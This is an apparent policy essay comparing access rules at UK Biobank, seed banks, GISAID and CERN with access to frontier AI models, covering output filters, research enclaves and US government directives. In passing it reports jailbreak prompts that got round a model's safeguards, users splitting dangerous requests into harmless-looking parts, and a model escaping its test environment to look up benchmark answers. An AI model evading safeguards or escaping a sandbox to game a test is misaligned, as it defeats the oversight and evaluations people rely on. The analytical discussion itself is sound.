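A delay of a few days would not protect genetic data, because a person's DNA stays the same for life. It also reveals things about their relatives.

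The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a database of studies that link people's genes to their health. To request data, a scientist describes her project, and an official authorised to sign for her institution must support the request. A data access committee of government staff then checks that the project fits what the participants agreed to. If participants gave their data only for cancer research, for example, the committee should refuse a study of heart disease.

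Once approved, a researcher may use the data only for the approved project. She may not pass them on or try to identify anyone. Traditionally, researchers downloaded a copy to their institution's computers, and NIH had to trust the institution to look after it.

UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 British volunteers, started in the same way. From 2012, approved researchers downloaded data with names and other identifying details removed, according to a report by its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026). Projects had to be health-related and in the public interest. Each institution signed a material transfer agreement that required researchers to delete the data when their project ended.

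Sequencing the volunteers' whole genomes made the collection much larger, so UK Biobank built a hosted platform where researchers could analyse the data without downloading them. The platform opened in 2021, but researchers could still download most kinds of data other than the whole genomes. In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the only route for nearly all new projects. By then the platform had thousands of project workspaces.

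### Borrowed logins and unchecked exports

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered summaries that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, including one that advertised data on all 500,000.

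Two of the hospitals involved said the sellers were not registered on the research projects. One was a postgraduate who used a colleague's login, and the other was a temporary employee who used a registered researcher's account. The source of the remaining listing is unclear, because a screenshot pointed to one project and the dataset to another. UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify what the hospitals told it.

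The platform blocked downloads of the files that UK Biobank supplied. But researchers need to export their own results to publish them, and nothing checked what those exports contained. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the data tables and exported them as if they were results.

UK Biobank already knew about this weakness. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and the health service to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had a system for checking exports, but it left the other health data there without such a system.

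The weakness also made the leak hard to notice. UK Biobank was already paying a company to watch the internet for its data, but it learned of the listings from a researcher. It had more success tracing them, and in two cases its staff identified a project from screenshots by matching the records to those they had supplied.

### Closing the platform

UK Biobank banned the hospitals it had linked to the listings and closed the platform to everyone. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It knows of no case of anyone identifying a participant from its data without that person's help, but accepts that someone could by combining the data with public information. In the first month it received about 1,700 calls and emails about the incident, and few participants asked to withdraw.

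The closure affected thousands of projects whose researchers had done nothing wrong. UK Biobank promised researchers six extra months in *Re-opening the UKB-RAP*, and the platform was still closed at the start of July, according to its *How will I know when my access to the UKB-RAP has been* (2026). Researchers who rely on an enclave can all lose access at once because of someone else's actions.

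UK Biobank decided not to reopen the platform until it could check exports, probably by hand at first, and planned an automated system for early 2027. According to its report, the same kind of leak should then no longer be possible. That seems too confident, because although a checker should catch a table with a row for each participant, somebody could disguise the records or photograph the screen. Export checks are better at preventing the theft of half a million records than the theft of a few.

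The platform also cannot protect data that researchers downloaded before 2024. UK Biobank now wants proof that finished projects have deleted their copies and plans to audit some of them. A steward that starts by allowing downloads and later moves to an enclave still has to worry about every old copy.

*UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) rightly argues that vetting institutions and researchers is not enough, but vetting was still necessary with the enclave in place. The sellers got in because registered researchers had shared their logins or failed to protect them, and they got the data out because nobody checked the exports.

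### Excluding whole countries

The United States has restricted access by location. In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from dbGaP and its other controlled-access databases. That month, the Justice Department also began restricting bulk transfers of Americans' genetic data to those countries. UK Biobank had long argued that access to data should depend on scientific value and compliance, not geopolitics.

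The 2026 leak gives the American approach some support. All the institutions linked to the three listings were Chinese. British regulators have little power over a hospital in China, so UK Biobank depended on those institutions and on Alibaba to find out what had happened and stop it.

But a country ban would not have fixed the platform, because a researcher in London could have lent out a login just as easily and the export would still have worked. A ban also excludes honest scientists, perhaps including the person who reported the leak, who UK Biobank presumes was in China. Checking exports would protect the data whichever country the user was in.

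### Filtering a model's answers

Using an AI model through a company's interface is like working in a data enclave, because the weights stay with the company and only the answers leave. Many companies also screen those answers, as the Rubin Observatory screens its alerts, though screening a model's answers is harder.

Rubin's software has to measure how fast an object moves and look it up in a catalogue, whereas an AI filter has to assess what a reader could do with a piece of text, which may be equally useful to a defender and an attacker. Rubin's software can also judge each satellite streak by itself, but an AI user can split a dangerous project into questions that look harmless individually.

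People also try to deceive AI filters. An attacker whose request is blocked will reword it and try again. By contrast, the satellites' owners want Rubin's filter to work, and the astronomers who receive the alerts are looking for asteroids and exploding stars.

Even a fairly accurate filter can block far more honest users than attackers. Suppose a company receives a million requests about security in a day, and 100 of them come from attackers. Its filter stops 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others:

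| | Requests | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Honest users | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter blocks about 105 honest requests for every malicious one. Even if the company cut the error rate for honest users to 0.1%, the filter would still block more than ten honest requests for every malicious one. Magic had the same problem because real satellites were much rarer than camera faults.

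The Pan-STARRS team could count Magic's mistakes because they had the original images, but an AI user sees only a refusal. Companies could have reviewers examine a random sample of blocked requests and publish the share that turned out to be harmless. They could also copy Rubin's exception for dangerous asteroids by giving fast access to a human reviewer to hospitals and other users who may need help during an attack.

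Filters work better when a company can list what it wants to stop. The company can compare the output of a DNA-design model with known dangerous sequences, as DNA suppliers already do with orders. It can also look for stolen passwords or copies of confidential files. Such a list would miss new dangers, but it would block few honest users.

Delaying publication is useful when the information becomes less dangerous over time. Details of a software flaw are much less useful to attackers once most people have installed the fix, so a company can tell the software's owner first and publish later. A delay may not help with instructions for making a pathogen, which could be just as dangerous in ten years.

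### Studying a model from the inside

A chat interface is a very restrictive enclave for scientists who want to know how a model works. They can only ask questions and read the answers, whereas UK Biobank's researchers could run their own programs on individual records. Researchers can already examine open-weight models in full, but their findings may not hold for the strongest models.

An enclave could give many more scientists the white-box access that only a few evaluators might get today. It would build on Shevlane's idea of letting researchers send code to the developer and receive the results. Researchers could record the activity inside the network as it answers a question, change part of that activity and see how the answer changes. They could also train a copy to behave badly and test whether existing methods detect the problem. These experiments would help them find out, for example,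 whether a model's written reasoning is what leads to its answer.

Model weights are easier than health records to protect in an enclave because they are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the enclave lets researchers export a combined ten megabytes a day. That is plenty for graphs, tables and code, but copying the weights would take about 274 years. The limit has to apply to everyone together, because 1,000 people exporting ten megabytes a day each could copy the weights in 100 days.

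A dangerous answer might fit on one page, so a size limit would not stop anyone from taking it. Research on a model's internals often requires turning off its safeguards, and a researcher who can read the answers can memorise or photograph them. For the most dangerous subjects, the enclave could hide the answers and have a separate program grade them. The researcher would see the grades, along with measurements of the network's activity. Some studies would be impossible without the text, but many would need only the numbers.

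Somebody would still have to check what researchers export. METR needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish. A company may legitimately protect its trade secrets, but it might also want to block embarrassing findings. The checker should therefore be independent of the company and able to refuse an export only for reasons set out in advance, such as a trade secret or a dangerous detail. The checker would also need a deadline, because a long delay could make a finding about a fast-changing model useless.

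Researchers would also have to trust whoever runs the enclave. A company's staff could read the researchers' code and learn their unpublished ideas. The company could also give them a different model from the one its customers use. To make such a switch detectable, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and let an auditor check that the enclave and the public service both run the weights with that fingerprint.

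Scientists should not have to share logins. A security key does not prevent sharing, because a researcher can lend the key to a colleague. Approving new team members quickly would remove one reason to share. For the most sensitive work, researchers could use a supervised room. This would exclude people who cannot travel, so the enclave should require it only for experiments in which researchers need to read dangerous answers.

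## Who holds the resource, and who can refuse access

UK Biobank could shut out thousands of researchers in 2026 because it held the data and ran the main platform for using them. Every steward has some version of this power, but stewards differ in who gave it to them, what they must do before using it, and who can overrule them.

### Seeds held in trust

CGIAR's centres gathered seeds for decades without settling who owned them. The question became urgent in the early 1990s, when the Convention on Biological Diversity gave countries control over their genetic resources but left out samples already in gene banks. Many of those came from developing countries, which worried that somebody would sell or patent them.

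In October 1994, twelve centres signed agreements with FAO to hold their listed samples in trust for the benefit of the international community, and developing countries in particular. The centres kept the samples and decided how to store them, but promised not to claim ownership or seek intellectual property rights over them. They also had to require anyone who received a sample to make the same promise.

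In 1998 a campaign group revealed that Australian institutions had applied for plant-variety rights on two chickpeas from CGIAR's centre in India. The institutions withdrew their applications after protests. Because of the trust, the protesters could cite a published promise, but an outside group had to find the breach. CGIAR's centre in Colombia had a harder case. It challenged a 1999 US patent on a yellow bean that closely resembled beans in its collection, and the case lasted until 2009.

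In 2006 eleven centres signed new agreements with the Plant Treaty's governing body. They agreed to follow its policies and to supply seeds under the treaty's rules, normally with the standard contract. The treaty's secretary may inspect their work. If war or a disaster threatens a collection, the secretary can help move it, provided the host country agrees. A member country can get back samples of seeds collected on its territory without signing the contract.

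These terms leave a centre little room to refuse anyone. It cannot turn down a breeder because it dislikes her government or prefers another customer. No AI company has accepted a comparable limit on its power to refuse access to its strongest models. A company could promise to admit everyone who meets its published criteria, but it would give up more than a gene bank does, because a gene bank has no commercial reason to favour some recipients over others.

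### A vault that only the depositor can open

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 inside a mountain on an Arctic island, stores more than a million spare seed samples for the world's gene banks. Norway owns the building, but each gene bank still owns the seeds it deposits, and only that gene bank may open its boxes or take seeds out. A breeder who wants a sample has to ask the gene bank that deposited it.

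The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA), a CGIAR centre, kept its main gene bank near Aleppo in Syria. The gene bank held about 150,000 samples, including old varieties of wheat, barley and lentils. As the civil war drew nearer, ICARDA moved its headquarters to Lebanon and sent copies of most of the collection to Svalbard. By 2015 it could no longer run the gene bank normally, so it asked Svalbard to return some of its boxes.

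The first withdrawal, of about 38,000 samples, went to Lebanon and Morocco. Staff there planted the seeds to produce more, made further withdrawals in 2017 and 2019, and began sending fresh copies back to the vault in 2017. The rescue worked because ICARDA had made its copies before it needed them and did not have to persuade Norway that it deserved them.

Copying a model's weights to a vault would be riskier than backing up a seed collection, because thieves could then steal the weights from a second place. AI users mainly need protection against losing the service. A hospital that uses a model to defend its network needs to know what it can use instead if the developer or a government withdraws the model, such as an older one that the developer has promised to keep running.

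### GISAID's conditions and suspended accounts

GISAID is a privately run database of virus sequences. Scientists proposed it in 2006, during the bird-flu dispute, because many laboratories did not want to put their data in public archives where rivals could use it to publish first. It opened in 2008. Users must identify themselves and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, to try to collaborate with them, and not to share the data with anyone who has not accepted the same terms.

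These conditions probably led laboratories to share more. By 2023 they had uploaded more than 15 million coronavirus sequences, far more than the fully open archives had received. The total does not show how much each condition contributed, since laboratories also choose a database that others already use. But it is good evidence that requiring registration need not keep people away.

In March 2023 an international group of researchers found genetic sequences from a Wuhan market linked to early Covid-19 cases, which Chinese scientists had uploaded to the GISAID database. Some samples that had tested positive for the virus also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. When the group published a report, GISAID suspended the researchers' access and accused them of breaking its rules on working with the data's suppliers. The researchers said they had offered to collaborate.

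GISAID both wrote the rules and decided whether the researchers had broken them. Journalists at *Science* reported that year that other scientists had also lost access or feared losing it, and that it was hard to find out who governed the organisation. Laboratories might stop uploading if anyone could publish first, but the public needed to know what the samples showed. An independent reviewer could have considered both interests.

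GISAID's future now depends partly on the pandemic negotiations. The African and European proposals for the unfinished annex both rely on recognised databases, so governments will have to decide what a private database must disclose about itself to qualify. GISAID also has competition from newer databases such as Pathoplexus.

### CERN's break with Russia

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, worked with Soviet scientists through much of the Cold War. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states said they intended to let the laboratory's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. The Russian agreement ended on 30 November 2024, and about 500 people affiliated with Russian institutes lost their place at the laboratory.

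Scientists at Russian institutions lost access to CERN whether or not they had done anything wrong. The member states wanted to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, and they put that ahead of the principle that science should stay open. But they announced the decision more than two years before it took full effect, which gave experiments time to replace people and equipment. They also applied it to institutions instead of nationalities, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could stay. CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre in Russia, despite Ukrainian objections.

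International control therefore did not keep politics out of CERN. It did make the decision public and slow enough for people to prepare.

### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order on how the US government would examine the strongest AI models before release. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

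1. The agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get early access.

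Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. Officials also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Small organisations like these had little chance of joining Glasswing.

The government has a good reason to classify the test. If it published the exact tasks, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worried officials most. But because the test is classified, developers have to ask the government where the threshold lies, and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats similar models alike.

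### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail.

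The directive rested on export-control law, which governments normally use to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known case of these powers being used in this way. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

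Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what alarmed the government. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

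Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others supported parts of it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those that other public models already posed. According to Anthropic, government testers also agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. For several days, some organisations could use the more dangerous model while nobody could use the safer one. Officials could defend this sequence because they knew who was using Mythos 5 and could not know who would use Fable 5. But it fits poorly with the evidence that Fable 5's disputed abilities were already common.

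Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious weaknesses and computing power for joint research. These measures may be useful, but the company agreed to them while it was trying to get its products back on sale.

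### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. About 20 customers got access to GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and OpenAI did not name them.

Accounts differ on the government's role in deciding who got access. OpenAI's announcement described a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only told officials their names. But Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but said publicly that this should not become the normal way to release models.

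*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported on 8 July that OpenAI would make the models generally available the next day, less than two weeks after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying that companies do not need its permission.

Later that month the government's role appeared to grow. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, summarised a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners in Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

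A company could legally have refused, but the directive of 12 June would have weighed on its decision. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat effectively turned a voluntary arrangement into a licence. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and strongly critical of Trump, but its point about incentives does not depend on its politics. A company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's product will find it hard to refuse the next request.

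### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and went through it with companies at the White House. They did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies that were not invited could not read the rules.

In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details of the framework, which covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. Open models are exempt. During the 30-day review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. It was unclear who could become a trusted partner, and whether foreign governments would be eligible.

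The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the framework's criteria, the companies it covered or the names of the partners. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Large companies had read the rules, but most open-source developers had not. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes critics' fear that the government was quietly choosing who would get a head start.

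By September companies badly wanted to become trusted partners, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported little understanding of how membership worked. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Government officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Those reports could have let outsiders compare the government's decisions with its evidence.

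In December the companies still run the programmes that most people apply through. Anthropic decides applications for its two lower cybersecurity tiers and reviews applicants for the highest tier with the government. It has also released two newer public models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. An applicant still cannot tell from this whether officials see the lists for the lower tiers, or what would make them object to an applicant.

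### Europe's agency outside the door

Anthropic did not include ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, when it started Glasswing in April. Britain's AI Security Institute did get access to Mythos Preview. *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes weeks of talks between Anthropic and the European Commission, which ended when ENISA gained access on 1 June. Eleven days later, the American directive cut ENISA off from Mythos 5. The directive did not cover Anthropic's older models, so ENISA may have been able to keep using Mythos Preview.

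European law gave ENISA little help. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's AI Office holds published legal powers to request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. But these powers to check compliance don't include a right to use a model to defend hospitals and power grids. To use one that way, a public agency had to persuade a private company, and the company's government could still refuse access.

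Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes two choices for middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier developers. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access. This may bring benefits, but it does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Or they can coordinate with each other by sharing warnings, forming teams that respond to attacks across borders and bargaining with AI companies as a bloc.

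Chatham House, which favours coordination, published its advice nine days before the directive. The directive made the weakness of alignment much clearer, because even close American allies lost access overnight. According to RUSI, nobody discussed the directive when those allies' leaders met Trump and AI executives at the G7 summit that month.

Some governments and companies are trying to build their own models or infrastructure. The European Commission announced measures on technological independence. British defence and technology companies proposed a national frontier model, and a group of Latin American institutions has developed Latam-GPT. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such models may not match the strongest American ones, but a country that has a copy of a model's weights can keep using the model whatever the US government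 decides.

The United States has a practical reason to make access to its AI models more predictable. If it restricts them mainly to preserve an advantage over China, other countries may adopt Chinese models instead.

### The case for national control

A government can know things an AI company does not. Its intelligence agencies may have seen a hostile group looking for exactly the ability a new model provides, and may be unable to tell the company without revealing a source. They also know which military and civilian systems are easiest to attack.

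A company has a financial interest in releasing its model, so it may persuade itself that a weakness in its safeguards is minor, particularly if a rival is about to launch. Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same thing was reasonable in June, but every company could use it to justify a small increase in risk, and the increases would add up. Only a government can make all the companies in its territory stop at the same point.

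A company's customers and owners can influence it, but the people an attack would harm may be neither. Voters can at least remove a government. Even critics of the June decisions accept some state power over releases. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process. The Center for American Progress thinks that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

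These are good arguments for letting a government delay a dangerous model, but weaker ones for letting it choose the customers. The NSA may know whether a model could break into a power grid, but it has no obvious expertise in deciding which hospital or software company deserves early access. Officials would also struggle to check every customer. An official who spent one working day on each could approve about 250 a year, so checking 200,000 organisations in a year would take 800 officials.

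Choosing customers also creates opportunities for favouritism. The Trump administration was already in court with Anthropic after the Pentagon designated the company a security risk in a dispute over military uses of AI. There is no proof that the dispute influenced the June directive. But without published reasons, Anthropic could not rule that out, and other companies could reasonably wonder whether they might lose a product over a political disagreement. The Center for American Progress offers the hypothetical example of a government secretly giving one political party early access before an election.

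National control also does not reach much of what it is meant to control. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework depends on developers who want good relations with the US government, and it was never suited to open Chinese models such as Kimi K3, which an attacker can download without permission. Delaying a closed American model still helps if that model is clearly more dangerous than anything available for download, but in June the disputed abilities were not clearly more dangerous than those of downloadable models.

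### Companies, governments and international bodies

The record so far suggests different strengths for each kind of steward:

| | AI company | National government | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable to | Owners, and customers who can leave | Voters and courts in one country | Member governments |
| Speed | Hours | Hours in an emergency, weeks for a review | Years to change rules; faster when applying them |
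| Security | Sees how people use the model, but profits from releasing it | Has secret intelligence and can compel companies | Depends on host countries and what members disclose |
| Published criteria | Partial | Classified threshold and unpublished US framework | Usually public |
| Appeal | Usually a new application to the same company | Uncertain, and hardest for foreigners | Arbitration for seeds; none for countries that lose a vote |

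An international body as slow as the Plant Treaty's would be a poor choice to respond first to a new weakness. But governments could agree on what counts as a fair refusal and leave companies and national agencies to decide individual cases, much as CGIAR's centres apply the treaty's contract without asking its members about each packet of seed.

A company is best placed to act in the first few hours of an attack, because it can see the attack in its records and close the account. Its judgement deserves less trust when it has to choose between safety and sales, or rule on a complaint about itself. GISAID damaged its reputation by ruling on disputes in which it was involved, even though it had no shareholders.

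Published criteria would improve any of these arrangements at little risk. RUSI suggests starting with a shared vocabulary for levels of access, published conditions for starting a review, and a public account of what a trusted partner must show. The government could still keep the details of its hacking tests secret.

### What an appeal would need

In 2026 someone who lost access to a model could usually do little except apply again. As is standard in executive orders, the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company left off the partner list cannot rely on it in court.

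The directive against Anthropic was even harder to challenge. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which courts normally review federal agencies, though a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution. The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review any restriction on a model, whichever law the government uses, and suggests that Congress might be able to overrule some restrictions.

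Courts are often too slow to resolve disputes over access. Anthropic's case over the Pentagon's designation was still unresolved when Fable 5 became unavailable and was later restored. A useful appeal would have to finish within days and could not require the government to leave a dangerous model running in the meantime.

One solution is to let a suspension start immediately but expire unless a reviewer acts. The government could be required to give written reasons within two days, with any secret parts going only to a reviewer with security clearance. The company would have three days to reply, and the reviewer would then have five days to confirm, narrow or end the suspension. If the reviewer did nothing, the suspension would lapse on the tenth day.

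In the Fable 5 case, the reviewer could have run Amazon's prompts on other public models to check Anthropic's claim. If the claim was correct, Fable 5 might have returned on 22 June instead of 1 July. If the government had secret evidence of something worse, the reviewer could have kept the model offline without revealing that evidence. The reviewer could also have asked whether a rule based on nationality made sense when the reported weakness worked equally well for Americans.

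Individual users need a simpler process. A company that may have removed someone by mistake should restore their previous access while it checks, unless it has evidence of misuse. For other refusals, a different member of staff could review the evidence. Companies could jointly pay for an outside panel to hear the most serious cases, such as a permanent ban on an organisation that protects critical systems. The panel should publish its reasoning without naming the applicant, so others can see how the criteria work in practice.

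Foreign users would still be in a weak position, because an American reviewer's first duty would be to American security. They could ask AI companies for contracts that provide continued access to an older model and, where the law allows it, notice before a withdrawal. Microsoft has publicly promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. An AI company could make the same promise about its models, though it would probably have to obey the order until the court ruled.

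## Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

The people who run seed banks and research telescopes have hardly ever had to deal with someone who wanted to use what they share to hurt large numbers of people. AI companies have to assume that such people will seek access. Rules that have worked at a seed bank for decades might therefore fail quickly with a frontier model.

### Broad access to harmless things

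Across the institutions discussed so far, access gets narrower as the possible harm grows:

| Resource | Worst plausible harm | Who can get it | Problems on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on Webb | Unfair allocation | Anyone may compete | Possible favouritism on panels |
| Crop seeds | Private appropriation | Anyone who accepts the contract for a permitted use | Disputed rights claims, very little payment |
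| Volunteers' health data | Exposure of medical and genetic details | Approved researchers | Records offered for sale in 2026 |
| Pandemic influenza viruses | An epidemic | Network laboratories, and others with a WHO contract | Patent claims before the framework existed |
| Anthrax, plague and similar agents | Mass deaths | 230 registered US institutions in 2024 | The 2001 anthrax letters |
| Smallpox virus | A global epidemic | Two repositories | Forgotten vials found in 2014 |

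More dangerous materials tend to get stricter rules. Governments limited smallpox to two repositories because it is so dangerous, and CGIAR can send wheat to almost anyone partly because wheat is not dangerous. Judged by the table alone, the seed contract would therefore look like a better defence against attacks than the controls on anthrax. Medical researchers face the same problem when doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients. More of those patients die, so the drug looks worse than it is.

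A record without serious attacks may be very weak evidence that vetting works. Suppose a seed bank has a 99% chance of getting through a decade without a serious attack if it vets every recipient, and a 98% chance if it vets nobody. An attack-free decade is then only 1.01 times as likely with vetting as without it. For a dangerous pathogen, the chances might be 90% and 60%, which would make an attack-free decade 1.5 times as likely with vetting, and that is stronger evidence but still weak.

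We could test whether the rules themselves prevented harm by comparing how much harm occurred under different rules for the same resource. Attacks using pathogens are too rare for this comparison to show much. UK Biobank could allow such a comparison because it changed its rules in 2024 while its data stayed just as sensitive, but it is still finding out what happened to the copies researchers had already downloaded.

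Stewards can measure how well their vetting works, even if few real attackers have applied, by sending themselves false applications and counting how many succeed. Larry Wayne Harris's order for plague bacteria was in effect one of these tests, and a forged letterhead was enough to get past the check. An AI company could pay people to apply for its most permissive tier with invented employers and work samples, then publish the share of these applications it approved.

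The selection problem matters less for lessons about money and fairness, because many people had a reason to get around the rules on both. Seed companies saved money by avoiding payment, so the contract's low income is a fair measure of how well its payment terms worked. Astronomers competed hard for telescope time, so the panels that allocated it had real opportunities to be biased. But the absence of attacks using seeds or telescopes is almost no evidence of whether vetting would stop an attack using AI. The pathogen and health-data cases, which include a deadly attack and a leak, are better evidence.

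### Copies that nobody can recall

The recall of smallpox samples largely worked, despite the forgotten vials, because the virus was in a limited number of freezers. A company that has published a model's weights cannot organise a similar recall.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a company can do with a model it hosts but not with a downloaded copy, such as update its safeguards, limit how fast people use it and investigate abuse. Other people can also remove the safeguards from published weights.

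Safety tests also lose some of their value, because evaluators examine one version of a model and users may then retrain it, merge it with other models or connect it to software that lets it act by itself. Users can post the result for others to change again, and nobody has to test the new versions. The seed contract at least applies to each new recipient of a sample and to unfinished varieties bred from it.

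A company cannot undo the publication of a model, so publishing a dangerous one is a much worse mistake than holding back a harmless one for too long. The company can still publish the harmless model next month.

### Many purposes and short lives

Someone who receives a seed from the pool promises to use it for food and agriculture, and a wheat seed has few other uses. But a hospital that gets access to a frontier model to summarise patients' notes could use the same account to look for flaws in a bank's software, so its stated purpose does little to limit how the hospital could use the model. Toh and Jain apply similar reasoning to the models themselves. They would put a powerful model in the stricter tier that matches its abilities, even if its developer offered it for education.

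Models also replace each other quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how OpenAI and DeepSeek announced comparable models in early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic released much better ones within months, and then an update from DeepSeek nearly caught up again.

Models from the Chinese company Moonshot improved even faster at one dangerous skill, exploiting real software flaws. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced an upgrade, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of this skill and K3.1 Pro solved 81%.

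Frontier AI changes too fast for anything like the Plant Treaty's 12 years of talks. A rule that names particular models will be out of date within months, so rules have to refer to what models can do, and somebody has to keep measuring that. Evidence about the rules also goes out of date, because by the time anyone knows whether a vetting scheme worked for one model, its users have probably moved to another.

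### Private owners and tireless users

An AI company, unlike a gene bank, can gain by refusing to share with a competitor. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had a policy that could quietly make its model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system, but dropped it after researchers complained. Konwinski objects mainly to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make.

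Commercial interests can also lead a company to publish its weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and hosted access to Kimi K3 even after other companies start hosting it. So a model may be closed or open mainly because of how its owner earns money. The treaty's members, by contrast, pooled collections that governments and public institutions already controlled, so they never had to persuade a company to give up a product that had cost billions of dollars to develop.

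One approved user can also do more with frontier AI. An astronomer using the Webb telescope is limited to the time awarded, and a microbiologist is limited by how much lab work one person can do. An approved AI user can start hundreds of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a simulated company network. Breaking into it completely takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, got part of the way at an estimated cost of $46 per attempt. The network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack, but an attacker with agents can afford to fail many times, since 100 attempts at that price would cost $4,600.

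Agents may also do things their users never asked for, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. Toh and Jain suggest stricter tiers for systems that act for long periods with little supervision, even if they are no more capable than others. A steward could also grant a fixed amount of use, as observatories do with telescope time, and allow more for people who show they need it.

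### How soon a substitute arrives

There is no other source for someone refused a smallpox sample, but someone refused access to a frontier model can wait for an open-weight model that does the same things. For some abilities, that wait is getting shorter.

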